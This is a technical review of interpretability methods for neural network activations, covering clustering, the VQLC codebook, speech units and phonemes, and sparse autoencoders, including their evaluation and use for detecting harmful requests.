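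To test whether the model relied on the cluster, Yu and colleagues subtracted the cluster's mean from the marker's activation. This changed 44 per cent of RoBERTa's sentiment predictions, compared with 0.14 per cent for a random vector of the same length. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, it changed 9 per cent. However, the random vector is a weak control. A cluster's mean lies close to its members, so subtracting it removes almost the whole activation. For example, (3, 0.5) minus (3, 0.83) leaves (0, −0.33). A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so subtracting the random vector leaves most of the activation's content in place. The mean of another cluster would have been a fairer comparison. Garg and colleagues instead removed only the part of the activation that lies along the cluster's direction, which is a more targeted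 test but also has flaws.

### Why hierarchical clustering runs out of memory

Hierarchical clustering stores the distance between every pair of clusters to choose which two to merge, and at the start every activation is its own cluster. With n activations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 200,000 activations, that is about 20 billion distances, which take up 160 GB at 8 bytes each. The activations themselves, with 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, need only 0.6 GB. A program that stores the full square table, with each pair twice, needs 320 GB, and Dalvi and colleagues put the total at about 400 GB. A million activations would have 25 times as many pairs and need at least 4,000 GB. This is why the studies of BERT discard most of the text they start with.

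K-means compares each activation only with the current centroids. With 200,000 activations and 600 clusters, each pass computes 120 million distances, and this number grows in proportion to the amount of text.

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, tested whether k-means, which needs less computation than hierarchical clustering, produces worse clusters. They first fine-tuned BERT to tag words, so that known tags would shape its last layers, and then counted the clusters in which at least 95 per cent of the words had the same tag. With part-of-speech tags and 245,000 activations, 60 per cent of the k-means clusters met this threshold, against 48 per cent of the hierarchical ones. With 906,000 activations, too many for hierarchical clustering, the figure for k-means rose to 68 per cent, and the share of tags that had at least one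 such cluster rose from 60 to 76 per cent. On a more detailed set of grammatical tags, k-means led by only 3 points when both methods used the same amount of data. Both methods group activations to keep the squared distance to cluster means small, but hierarchical clustering can't undo a merger, while k-means keeps reassigning activations.

*Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) grouped stretches of speech into words, and found that hierarchical clustering recovered the different words better than k-means in all three languages tested. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, but a few words in any language are far more common than the rest. The studies of text by Dalvi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues cap the occurrences of each word at 10 and 20 respectively, which evens out the frequencies and probably hides this weakness of k-means.

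### VQLC: a codebook instead of clusters

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* starts from the premise that hierarchical clustering gives coherent groups but doesn't scale, and that k-means, which does scale, may give less coherent ones. Hawasly and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether k-means groups are less coherent. The proposed alternative, VQLC, is a small VQ-VAE trained on activations from the last layer of a frozen language model.

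**Encoder.** The encoder turns an activation h into

z = LN(Wh + b + r(h))

W is a learned matrix, r is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and LN is layer normalisation, which gives every vector a standard mean and spread. The term Wh is a linear function of the original activation h, and r(h) adds a limited correction. After normalisation the outputs have similar lengths, so the choice of code depends mostly on their direction.

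**Farthest-first initialization.** To spread out its starting codes, VQLC removes near-duplicate encoder outputs and takes the output farthest from the mean as the first code. Each further code is the output farthest from its nearest existing code. If the encoder outputs are the four activations from the clustering example and VQLC chooses three codes, the first is (0, 4), the farthest from the mean of (2.25, 1.625). The second is (4, 0), the farthest from (0, 4). The third is (2, 2), because its squared distance to the nearest existing code is 8, compared with 1.25 for (3, 0.5).

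VQLC updates its codes with moving averages. It treats a code as dead if nothing is assigned to it for 100 training steps, and it restarts at most two dead codes per step.

**Concept construction.** After training, VQLC runs the frozen encoder over the training data once more and averages the outputs assigned to each of the 400 codes. Each concept consists of this average and the words assigned to the code. VQLC uses the average instead of the code itself because the code still reflects earlier training steps, when the encoder was different. A new activation is assigned to the nearest code, so VQLC doesn't need LACOAT's separate classifier.

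VQLC processes activations in small batches, so its memory use grows little as their number increases. On 2,048-dimensional activations from Qwen2.5-3B, it needed 1.94 GB of GPU memory for 10,000 activations and 2.54 GB for 500,000, while k-means went from 1.81 to 17.52 GB. LACOAT reached 229 GB of RAM at 200,000 activations and failed beyond that. VQLC took about 9 minutes for 500,000 activations and k-means about 7, while LACOAT took 3.5 hours for 100,000. K-means can also work in small batches, so part of its memory disadvantage comes from the implementation used.

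### Ablation, judges and a comparison with sparse autoencoders

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* tests the concepts by ablation. It removes the part that lies along the assigned concept's vector from the activation that determines the model's decision, then measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. A larger change suggests that the model relied more on that direction. The table gives each model's average over three datasets, which cover news topics, film reviews and toxic comments.

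| Model | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT | K-means best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.574 | 0.498 | 0.577 | films, toxicity |
| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.562 | films, toxicity |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.049 | none |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.142 | news |

VQLC had the largest effect in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. K-means had the largest in the other five, each time by less than 0.02. VQLC's advantage is clearest on LLaMA, where its average effect was two and a half times that of k-means, but even there it depends on the measure. On news stories, ablation changed LLaMA's confidence by 0.028 with VQLC and 0.010 with k-means, but changed almost the same share of predictions (35.4 and 35.0 per cent). About two thirds of VQLC's average lead over k-means comes from one case, BERT on news, where k-means did unusually badly (0.504, against 0.749 for VQLC).

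VQLC's concept vectors are averages of encoder outputs, but the test removes them from the model's own activations. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, but training doesn't force a direction to represent the same thing in both, because the decoder can undo a linear change of coordinates. The large effects suggest that the model depends on these directions, though it is less clear what they represent.

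Each part of VQLC made a modest difference. Leaving out the correction r(h) reduced the confidence change by 0.004 to 0.012, and turning off the recovery of dead codes reduced it from 0.729 to 0.714 in the one case tested. Farthest-first initialization beat random initialization in three of four cases. In the fourth, Qwen on news, random initialization scored 0.226, higher than any of the three methods in the main comparison.

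Three language models, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, also ranked the concepts by how well they explained the predictions, on 50 examples for each combination of model and dataset. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the twelve combinations, LACOAT in three and k-means in one. K-means came first with LLaMA on news, where its average rank was 1.19, against 1.91 for LACOAT and 2.08 for VQLC. But agreement between the judges was also lowest there, at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.62 everywhere else. VQLC did not come first with LLaMA on any dataset, although LLaMA is the model on which it did best in the ablation test. The published prompt has a field for the name of each method, so the rankings may not have been blind.

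The comparison with sparse autoencoders used ready-made ones for two other models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. To make them resemble a codebook, the test assigned each activation to its strongest latent and averaged the activations that shared a latent. On Qwen, ablating these averages changed confidence by 0.338 on news, 0.058 on films and 0.093 on toxicity, compared with 0.444, 0.296 and 0.304 for VQLC. Assigning each activation to a single latent handicaps the autoencoder, which normally uses many at once. Setting the five strongest latents to zero had a larger effect than VQLC in two of six cases: toxicity on Qwen (0.327 against 0.304) and news on Gemma (0.229 against 0.180). VQLC also had the advantage of learning its codes from the same dataset that the test used, while the autoencoders were general-purpose.

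On the Qwen news data, grouping activations by their five strongest latents produced 176,251 groups, compared with 399 VQLC concepts. Most of the latent groups never appeared in the test set.

### Speech units and phonemes

Nobody has a full list of the concepts that a codebook for text should contain. For speech, researchers can check codes against the phonemes linguists have identified in each language, which come close to such a list.

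In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) used k-means codes to train a speech model without transcripts. They cut recordings into 20-millisecond frames, described each frame by simple acoustic features and clustered the frames into 100 units. They trained a transformer to predict the units of masked frames. They then clustered activations from the transformer's sixth layer into 500 units and trained a second model to predict those. They fitted the new clusters on a tenth of 960 hours of speech, or about 17 million frames, in batches of 10,000.

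Hsu and colleagues used three measures to compare units with speech sounds, or phones:

- Phone purity is the share of frames labelled correctly if every unit stands for its most common phone.
- Cluster purity is the share of frames that fall into the most common unit for their phone.
- Phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI) is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the unit is known. If H(phone) is the entropy of the phones and H(phone | unit) is the entropy that remains, PNMI = 1 − H(phone | unit) / H(phone).

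Suppose a recording has 50 frames of "a" and 50 of "s". Unit 1 contains 40 frames of "a" and 10 of "s", and unit 2 contains 10 of "a" and 40 of "s". Phone purity and cluster purity are both 0.80, and PNMI is 0.28. Splitting unit 2 into one unit with 10 frames of "a" and 20 of "s" and another with 20 of "s" leaves phone purity at 0.80, raises PNMI to 0.36 and lowers cluster purity to 0.60. Adding units can thus improve PNMI without any change in the activations. With one unit per frame, phone purity is 1.00 even though the units are useless, so comparisons are fair only between clusterings with the same number of units.

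HuBERT's activations score much higher in such comparisons. With 100 units, PNMI was 0.253 for the acoustic features and 0.575 for activations from the sixth layer. With 500 units, it was 0.287 and 0.686. Phones were therefore much easier to separate in the network's activations, even though it was trained without phonetic labels. Fitting the clusters on 1 hour of speech instead of 100 lowered PNMI by at most 0.012. More data helped much more in the text experiments by Hawasly and colleagues, perhaps because speech in any one language uses only a few dozen phonemes, nearly all of them common enough to appear within an hour.

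Later work has confirmed the match with phonemes, but only partly. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (Labrak, 2025) clustered activations from WavLM, a similar model, into 250 units. Units tended to specialise in particular phonemes, with some overlap between phonemes that sound alike. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 12 languages that were not in the models' original training data. With 256 units, HuBERT's PNMI in the six test languages was between 0.49 and 0.58, depending on the version of HuBERT and whether it had been trained further on 10 hours of the language.

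Poli and colleagues also turned the units into transcriptions and measured the error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the true number of phonemes. The best HuBERT version had an error rate of 98 per cent. SpidR, a newer model that predicts units directly, without k-means, had a rate of 62 per cent. Most of SpidR's errors were extra phonemes, which appear when the unit changes in the middle of a sound. With only one unit per phoneme, plus one for silence, the best error rate was 120 per cent. Common sounds such as "a" tend to take up several units, which leaves too few for the rare ones.

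Extra phonemes arise partly from clustering each frame on its own. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) accounts for the sequence of frames and reports phone purity 4 percentage points higher than k-means on HuBERT activations. *Phone-purity Guided Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) instead pulls each centroid towards the frames that have its most common phone label. This may help speech recognition, but it requires labels, so high purity would no longer show that the network had separated the phones by itself.

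### Overlapping properties, cluster counts and labels

All of these methods put each activation in exactly one cluster, although a word has many properties at once. Dalvi and colleagues describe a cluster of German football players' first names at the start of sentences, which needs four labels, for the nationality, the sport, the kind of name and the position in the sentence. If properties vary independently, separating them takes a cluster for every combination. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, more than the total number of clusters in the BERT study. No single code then represents "German", so a researcher who wants to change only that property can't do so by editing one code.

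The analyst also has to decide how many clusters to make. Dalvi and colleagues found two standard methods for choosing the number unreliable, so they settled on 1,000 by trying to avoid clusters with more than 1,000 words or fewer than five different words. Their annotators judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters would still be meaningful if merged, such as American rock bands and British rock bands, which together make a cluster of rock bands. Different numbers of clusters can therefore be equally reasonable. Hierarchical clustering records how narrow groups combine into broader ones, while k-means and VQLC produce a flat list. VQLC's ablation test also gives little guidance on the number, because RoBERTa's confidence on news changed by similar amounts with 200, 400 and 800 codes (0.720, 0.729 and 0.712).

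Clustering does not label the clusters it finds, and labelling them by hand takes time. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi proposed giving this task to ChatGPT in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (2023), and later studies often use language models this way. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) combines human and machine labels for k-means clusters in models of program code. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies hierarchical clustering to 24,000 activations of a robot-control model, few enough for the distances to fit in 2.3 GB. A second model then labels each cluster based on the samples nearest its centre, so the label may not fit samples near the edge.

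A fluent label can also obscure how poorly it fits its cluster. When Yu and colleagues told ChatGPT which prediction the model had made, ChatGPT explained how the cluster supported that prediction whether or not it was correct, so they withheld the prediction. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) goes further by treating machine-written labels only as hypotheses and excluding them from the measures it uses to discover concepts. Its summaries of the kinds of concepts it found still depend on those labels.

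## Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation with several latents at once, each of which can in principle stand for a single property. Unlike clustering, it therefore doesn't need a separate code for every combination of properties. The method is only partly discrete, since the latents' strengths are real numbers.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation by its active latents and their strengths. One SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active for each token. Identifying each active latent takes 14.6 bits, and they allowed 7 bits for its strength. The description therefore takes at most about 1,405 bits, roughly 950 to identify the latents and 455 to record their strengths. Since the order of the latents doesn't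 matter, the 950 bits could fall to about 650, but the discrete choice of latents would still account for more than half of the total. The original activation takes 5,376 bits, at 7 bits for each of its 768 numbers, though the SAE reproduces only 93 per cent of its variance.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE's encoder computes the latents' strengths from the activation x, as z = ReLU(Wx + a), and its decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths. Each latent's strength depends on the dot product of x with that latent's row of the matrix W. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has numbers. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

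The standard loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, small, but gradient descent can't minimize a count directly because it stays the same when a strength changes slightly. They therefore penalize the sum of the strengths instead. Implementations usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its strengths and double the lengths of its directions, which would lower the penalty without making the description sparser.

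### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of the latents that stay active. With the activation (3, 0.5) from the earlier examples, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 1, the loss for the first latent is (3 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 2.5 instead of 3. The loss for the second latent is (0.5 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 0, so the penalty removes this weak latent, as intended.

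Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They kept each SAE's choice of latents and recalculated their strengths to give the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the recalculated strengths were higher on average than the original ones.

Their own SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. Recalculating these strengths did not raise them on average. TopK also lets a researcher set L0 directly, instead of adjusting λ until L0 reaches the desired value. But it gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some can use more latents than others.

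JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). The threshold has no useful gradient, so training relies on approximations such as the straight-through estimator used for codebooks. The table compares the three methods on two activations, assuming the encoder finds the best strengths each method allows.

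| Method | Strengths for (3, 0.5) | Squared error | Strengths for (3, 2) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | 2.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3 and 0 | 0.25 | 3 and 0 | 4 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1 | 3 and 0 | 0.25 | 3 and 2 | 0 |

Correcting for shrinkage closed only some of the gap in reconstruction error between L1 and TopK, so TopK must also choose better latents or learn better directions. Gao and colleagues, who measured that gap, ranked TopK first overall among the methods they compared, which included a relative of JumpReLU. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their JumpReLU SAEs compared favourably with TopK. Each group was comparing its own preferred method with a rival's, so the ranking is uncertain.

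### From one-layer transformers to GPT-4

In 2023, two groups drew wide attention to the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, though researchers had trained them on images well before then. A team at Anthropic decomposed the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported latents that were easier to interpret than individual neurons. Early examples included latents for Arabic text, DNA sequences and legal terminology.

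A year later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the drop in performance with the drop caused by setting the activations to zero.

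A larger dictionary may not close this gap. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs, with one term that shrinks as the dictionary grows and another that depends only on k, the number of active latents. The second term is 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128, so even an unlimited dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. They suggest that some of the remainder may be unstructured noise or a different kind of structure. The formula holds only for small k, and the estimate for an unlimited dictionary extrapolates far beyond the sizes they trained.

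They also found that individual latents had fairly specific effects. Removing one latent at a time from GPT-2's activations mainly changed the model's predictions for the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the possible outputs, compared with about 60 per cent when they removed one coordinate of the residual stream. But they acknowledged that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

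Most researchers now use SAEs that others have trained. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict a component's output from its input.

### Dead latents

Latents can die much as codes in a codebook do. If a latent is zero for every input, the reconstruction doesn't depend on it, so it gets no gradient and stays at zero. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of their latents died. They note that an earlier SAE from Anthropic had 34 million latents, with only 12 million of them alive.

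Two changes reduced the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in the SAE for GPT-4. The first was to start training with each latent's encoder row equal to its decoder direction, so that a latent responds from the start to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The second was an extra loss that trains the dead latents to predict the error the active ones leave. For example, if the activation is (3, 2) and the active latents reconstruct it as (3, 0), the error is (0, 2). The extra loss then moves the dead latents with the strongest response to the activation towards (0, 2). VQLC restarts its dead codes on a similar principle.

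Seven per cent of 16 million is still more than a million dead latents. In the smaller SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, only about 0.1 per cent of latents were dead.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Enlarging the dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. This can reveal a real distinction, but Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a less useful case, in which an SAE had dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. They show why training for sparsity encourages splitting. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10 per cent of tokens, independently of each other, so that both occur in 1 per cent. An SAE can represent them in two ways:

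- With a latent for A and a latent for B, both are active when the properties occur together, and the average L0 is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.
- With separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both", no two are ever active together, and the average L0 is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19.

Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, so a sparsity objective favours the second, even though its third latent adds no new concept. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the version that takes fewer bits to transmit. Recording which latents are active takes 0.94 bits per token in the first version and 0.95 in the second, so this rule selects the first. If A and B occurred together in 8 per cent of tokens, the second version would take only 0.69 bits, and the rule would favour adding a latent for the combination.

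They applied the rule to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser SAEs with larger dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by memorising it.

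Feature absorption occurs when one property implies another. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE could use one latent for "animal" and add a second for "bird" when the animal is a bird. If 10 per cent of tokens concern animals and 2 per cent concern birds, these two latents contribute 0.12 to the average L0. The SAE can reduce this to 0.10 by including the animal component in the bird latent's direction and leaving the animal latent inactive on birds. Someone who read the passages that activate the animal latent would see only animals and would probably label it "animals", but a search that used this latent to find every mention of an animal would miss all the birds.

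Matryoshka SAEs are one response to absorption. Their training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations alone, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. A small dictionary has little room for a separate bird latent, so it benefits from an animal latent that also covers birds. Smith and colleagues thought this approach had made substantial progress on absorption. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page lists Matryoshka training among the features of Gemma Scope 2.

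### Binary and quantized latents

Many latents have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe one such latent. In the top 70% of its activation range it responds to documentation inside Python code, and below that it responds to various unrelated text. They tried to remove this ambiguity by setting every active latent's strength to 1, which turns an SAE into something close to a codebook with several codes active at once. Most of their experiments used transcoders for small language models, with 32 active latents.

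A language model scored the latents, a procedure known as automated interpretability. The model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description, then uses that description to predict where the latent is active in new passages. The score, F1, is 1 if every prediction is correct and falls with both false alarms and misses.

In a model with 135 million parameters, binary latents scored as well as or better than ordinary ones on average. But the binary transcoders had a few latents that were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No ordinary latent was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it was active, the ordinary latents scored slightly better. They suspect that information once carried by weak activations had moved into the very frequent latents.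 The binary versions also explained less variance and harmed the model's predictions more.

The results were more favourable to binary latents in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their average F1 was 0.88, against 0.78 for ordinary latents, and 0.80 against 0.66 after weighting. This was a single training run, and Quirke and colleagues still advise against binary latents for most purposes, but the result weakens their suggestion that ambiguity always returns in another form.

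Very frequent latents are a problem in ordinary SAEs too. An L0 penalty is the same for ten latents each active on 1 per cent of tokens as for one latent active on 10 per cent. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that rises with the square of a latent's frequency, which largely eliminated very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. Frequency-weighted interpretability stayed the same or improved.

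Rounding strengths to a limited number of levels adds much less error than making them binary. For the SAEs trained on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues needed only about 5 bits per strength, or 32 levels, which added about 0.0001 to a squared error of 0.0150. The result is formally a discrete description, but the levels are no easier to interpret than the original strengths.

### Partly random autoencoders score almost as well

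Quirke and colleagues also found a flaw in automated scoring. One latent that responded to words such as "search" and "looking" got a perfect score, although it was inactive on several other uses of the same words. The test compared active passages with randomly chosen ones, which seldom mention searching. A description can therefore score well even if it is much too broad.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores show that an SAE has learned anything. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values:

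- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting position must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only its threshold and its direction are learned.

The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAEs on every measure. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary SAEs. Its automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with their 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50. On a test of causal editing, which is changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris, it scored as high as 0.78, compared with their 0.72 to 0.74.

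The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests. They explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance and scored about 0.6 on causal editing. In the frozen-encoder version, only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. They did best on a test that uses a single latent to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story. On that test, the frozen-decoder version matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

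The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that can turn until its cosine with its starting point falls to 0.8 can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally perpendicular to it, so such a latent could have learned a good deal. Still, the experiment shows that the standard scores barely differ between directions that are free to move and those that aren't. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general.

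### Autoencoders for untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on several versions of each Pythia model, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the normal trained model, and others had random weights, either from before training or newly drawn to match the average and spread of the trained weights. In a control version, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

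In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The scores separated trained from random weights better in the smallest models. Anthropic's early work on a one-layer transformer had also found a clear difference.

A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. Such a latent can score well on interpretability because a description like "the word 'however'" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by measuring how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The trained model's latents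 therefore reflected something it had learned, but the interpretability score did not measure this.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga takes the result mainly as a sign that automated interpretability is still poor. That reading is reasonable, but much of the evidence that large SAEs are interpretable also comes from automated scores, because nobody can read millions of latents by hand.

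### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues looked for a practical task in which SAEs might beat simpler methods, and chose detecting harmful requests to Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chatbot. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations to find one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar kinds of request, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

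They trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed about half the gap.

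Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 113 classification tasks. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The chosen latents could also be puzzling. For example, the best latent for identifying whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women, although this still works as a classifier.

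After these results, the DeepMind team gave less priority to basic research on SAEs but did not abandon them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats this position while releasing the much larger set of SAEs for Gemma 3.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results come from tasks that start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a given topic. Labelled examples and strong simpler methods exist for such tasks, and prompting also beat SAEs at steering. An SAE is also at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation.

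They see more promise in using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. To learn what makes people click on news headlines, a researcher can train an SAE on representations of the headlines, find the latents that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. Latents from one such SAE covered protests, economic inequality and direct requests to the reader. The same approach can look for concepts that distinguish the speeches of the two parties in the US Congress. A linear probe can't produce such a list because it needs labels for a concept chosen in advance.

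Smith and colleagues had a success of this kind in their own study. While looking through the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one for question marks. All the harmful requests in their training data were instructions, so every question was harmless. They corrected this before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs, for example by looking at the texts on which a linear probe gave its highest values.

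The discovery argument is strongest when the aim is to learn about data. A hypothesis about headlines can be tested on new headlines, whether or not the language model uses the latent that led to it. The random baselines are a more serious objection when the aim is to learn how the model works, because an interpretable latent may not correspond to anything the model uses in its computation. Quirke and colleagues found little relation between how interpretable latents were and how much removing them harmed predictions, except among the most interpretable latents.

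Discovery also depends on which concepts the SAE finds. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, almost all the features that SAEs recovered were among the most common. When they made every feature equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 out of 3,200. If SAEs behave similarly on real activations, they will tend to miss rare concepts, which are the ones a researcher is least likely to think of without help.

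Researchers continued to find new uses for SAEs in 2026. *Latent Terms* (2026) applies them to search systems that represent documents as vectors. It uses latents in place of words in BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they contain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses latents as the units for explaining how a model reaches its output. Between 10,700 and 31,100 latents could matter for a single example, and the method has to include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra term. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) distinguishes latents that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions from those that influence its answers.

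*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structure. In its test, a judge sees four protein segments on which a latent is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The judge did better than chance at the 5 per cent level for 61 of 141 latents, compared with about seven expected by luck if none were interpretable. An earlier round of the study looked at latents that were active more often, and almost none had a clear meaning.

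## K-means and sparse autoencoders on the same activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often explain more than 90 per cent of the variance in a model's activations. This could be because activations are sums of a few features, but an SAE could also do well if activations fall into clusters. In that case, k-means should explain much of the variance too. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, at first took the SAE results as fairly solid evidence for sums of features, then spent a weekend testing the clustering explanation.

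### K-means on Pythia-70M

The experiment used layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Heimersheim ran k-means on a million activations from each layer, with 4,096 and 16,384 centroids, and compared the results with existing SAEs of similar dictionary sizes. In layer 3, k-means explained 85.7 per cent of the variance with the smaller codebook and 87.4 per cent with the larger one. In layer 4, it explained 72.0 and 75.1 per cent. Basic SAEs did about as well and better ones often exceeded 90 per cent, but both kinds of SAE used many latents per activation, while k-means used one centroid.

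The first version of the post reported a stronger result for k-means, which explained up to 90 per cent of the variance and was matched only by SAEs with more than 100 active latents. Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen, who also work on SAEs, helped find two errors. The smaller error was that Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean activation when computing the total variance, which raised the k-means scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. The larger error was that the two methods' scores were calculated differently. For k-means, Heimersheim had divided the average squared error by the average variance, as is conventional. The SAE scores came from a benchmark that computes this ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios.

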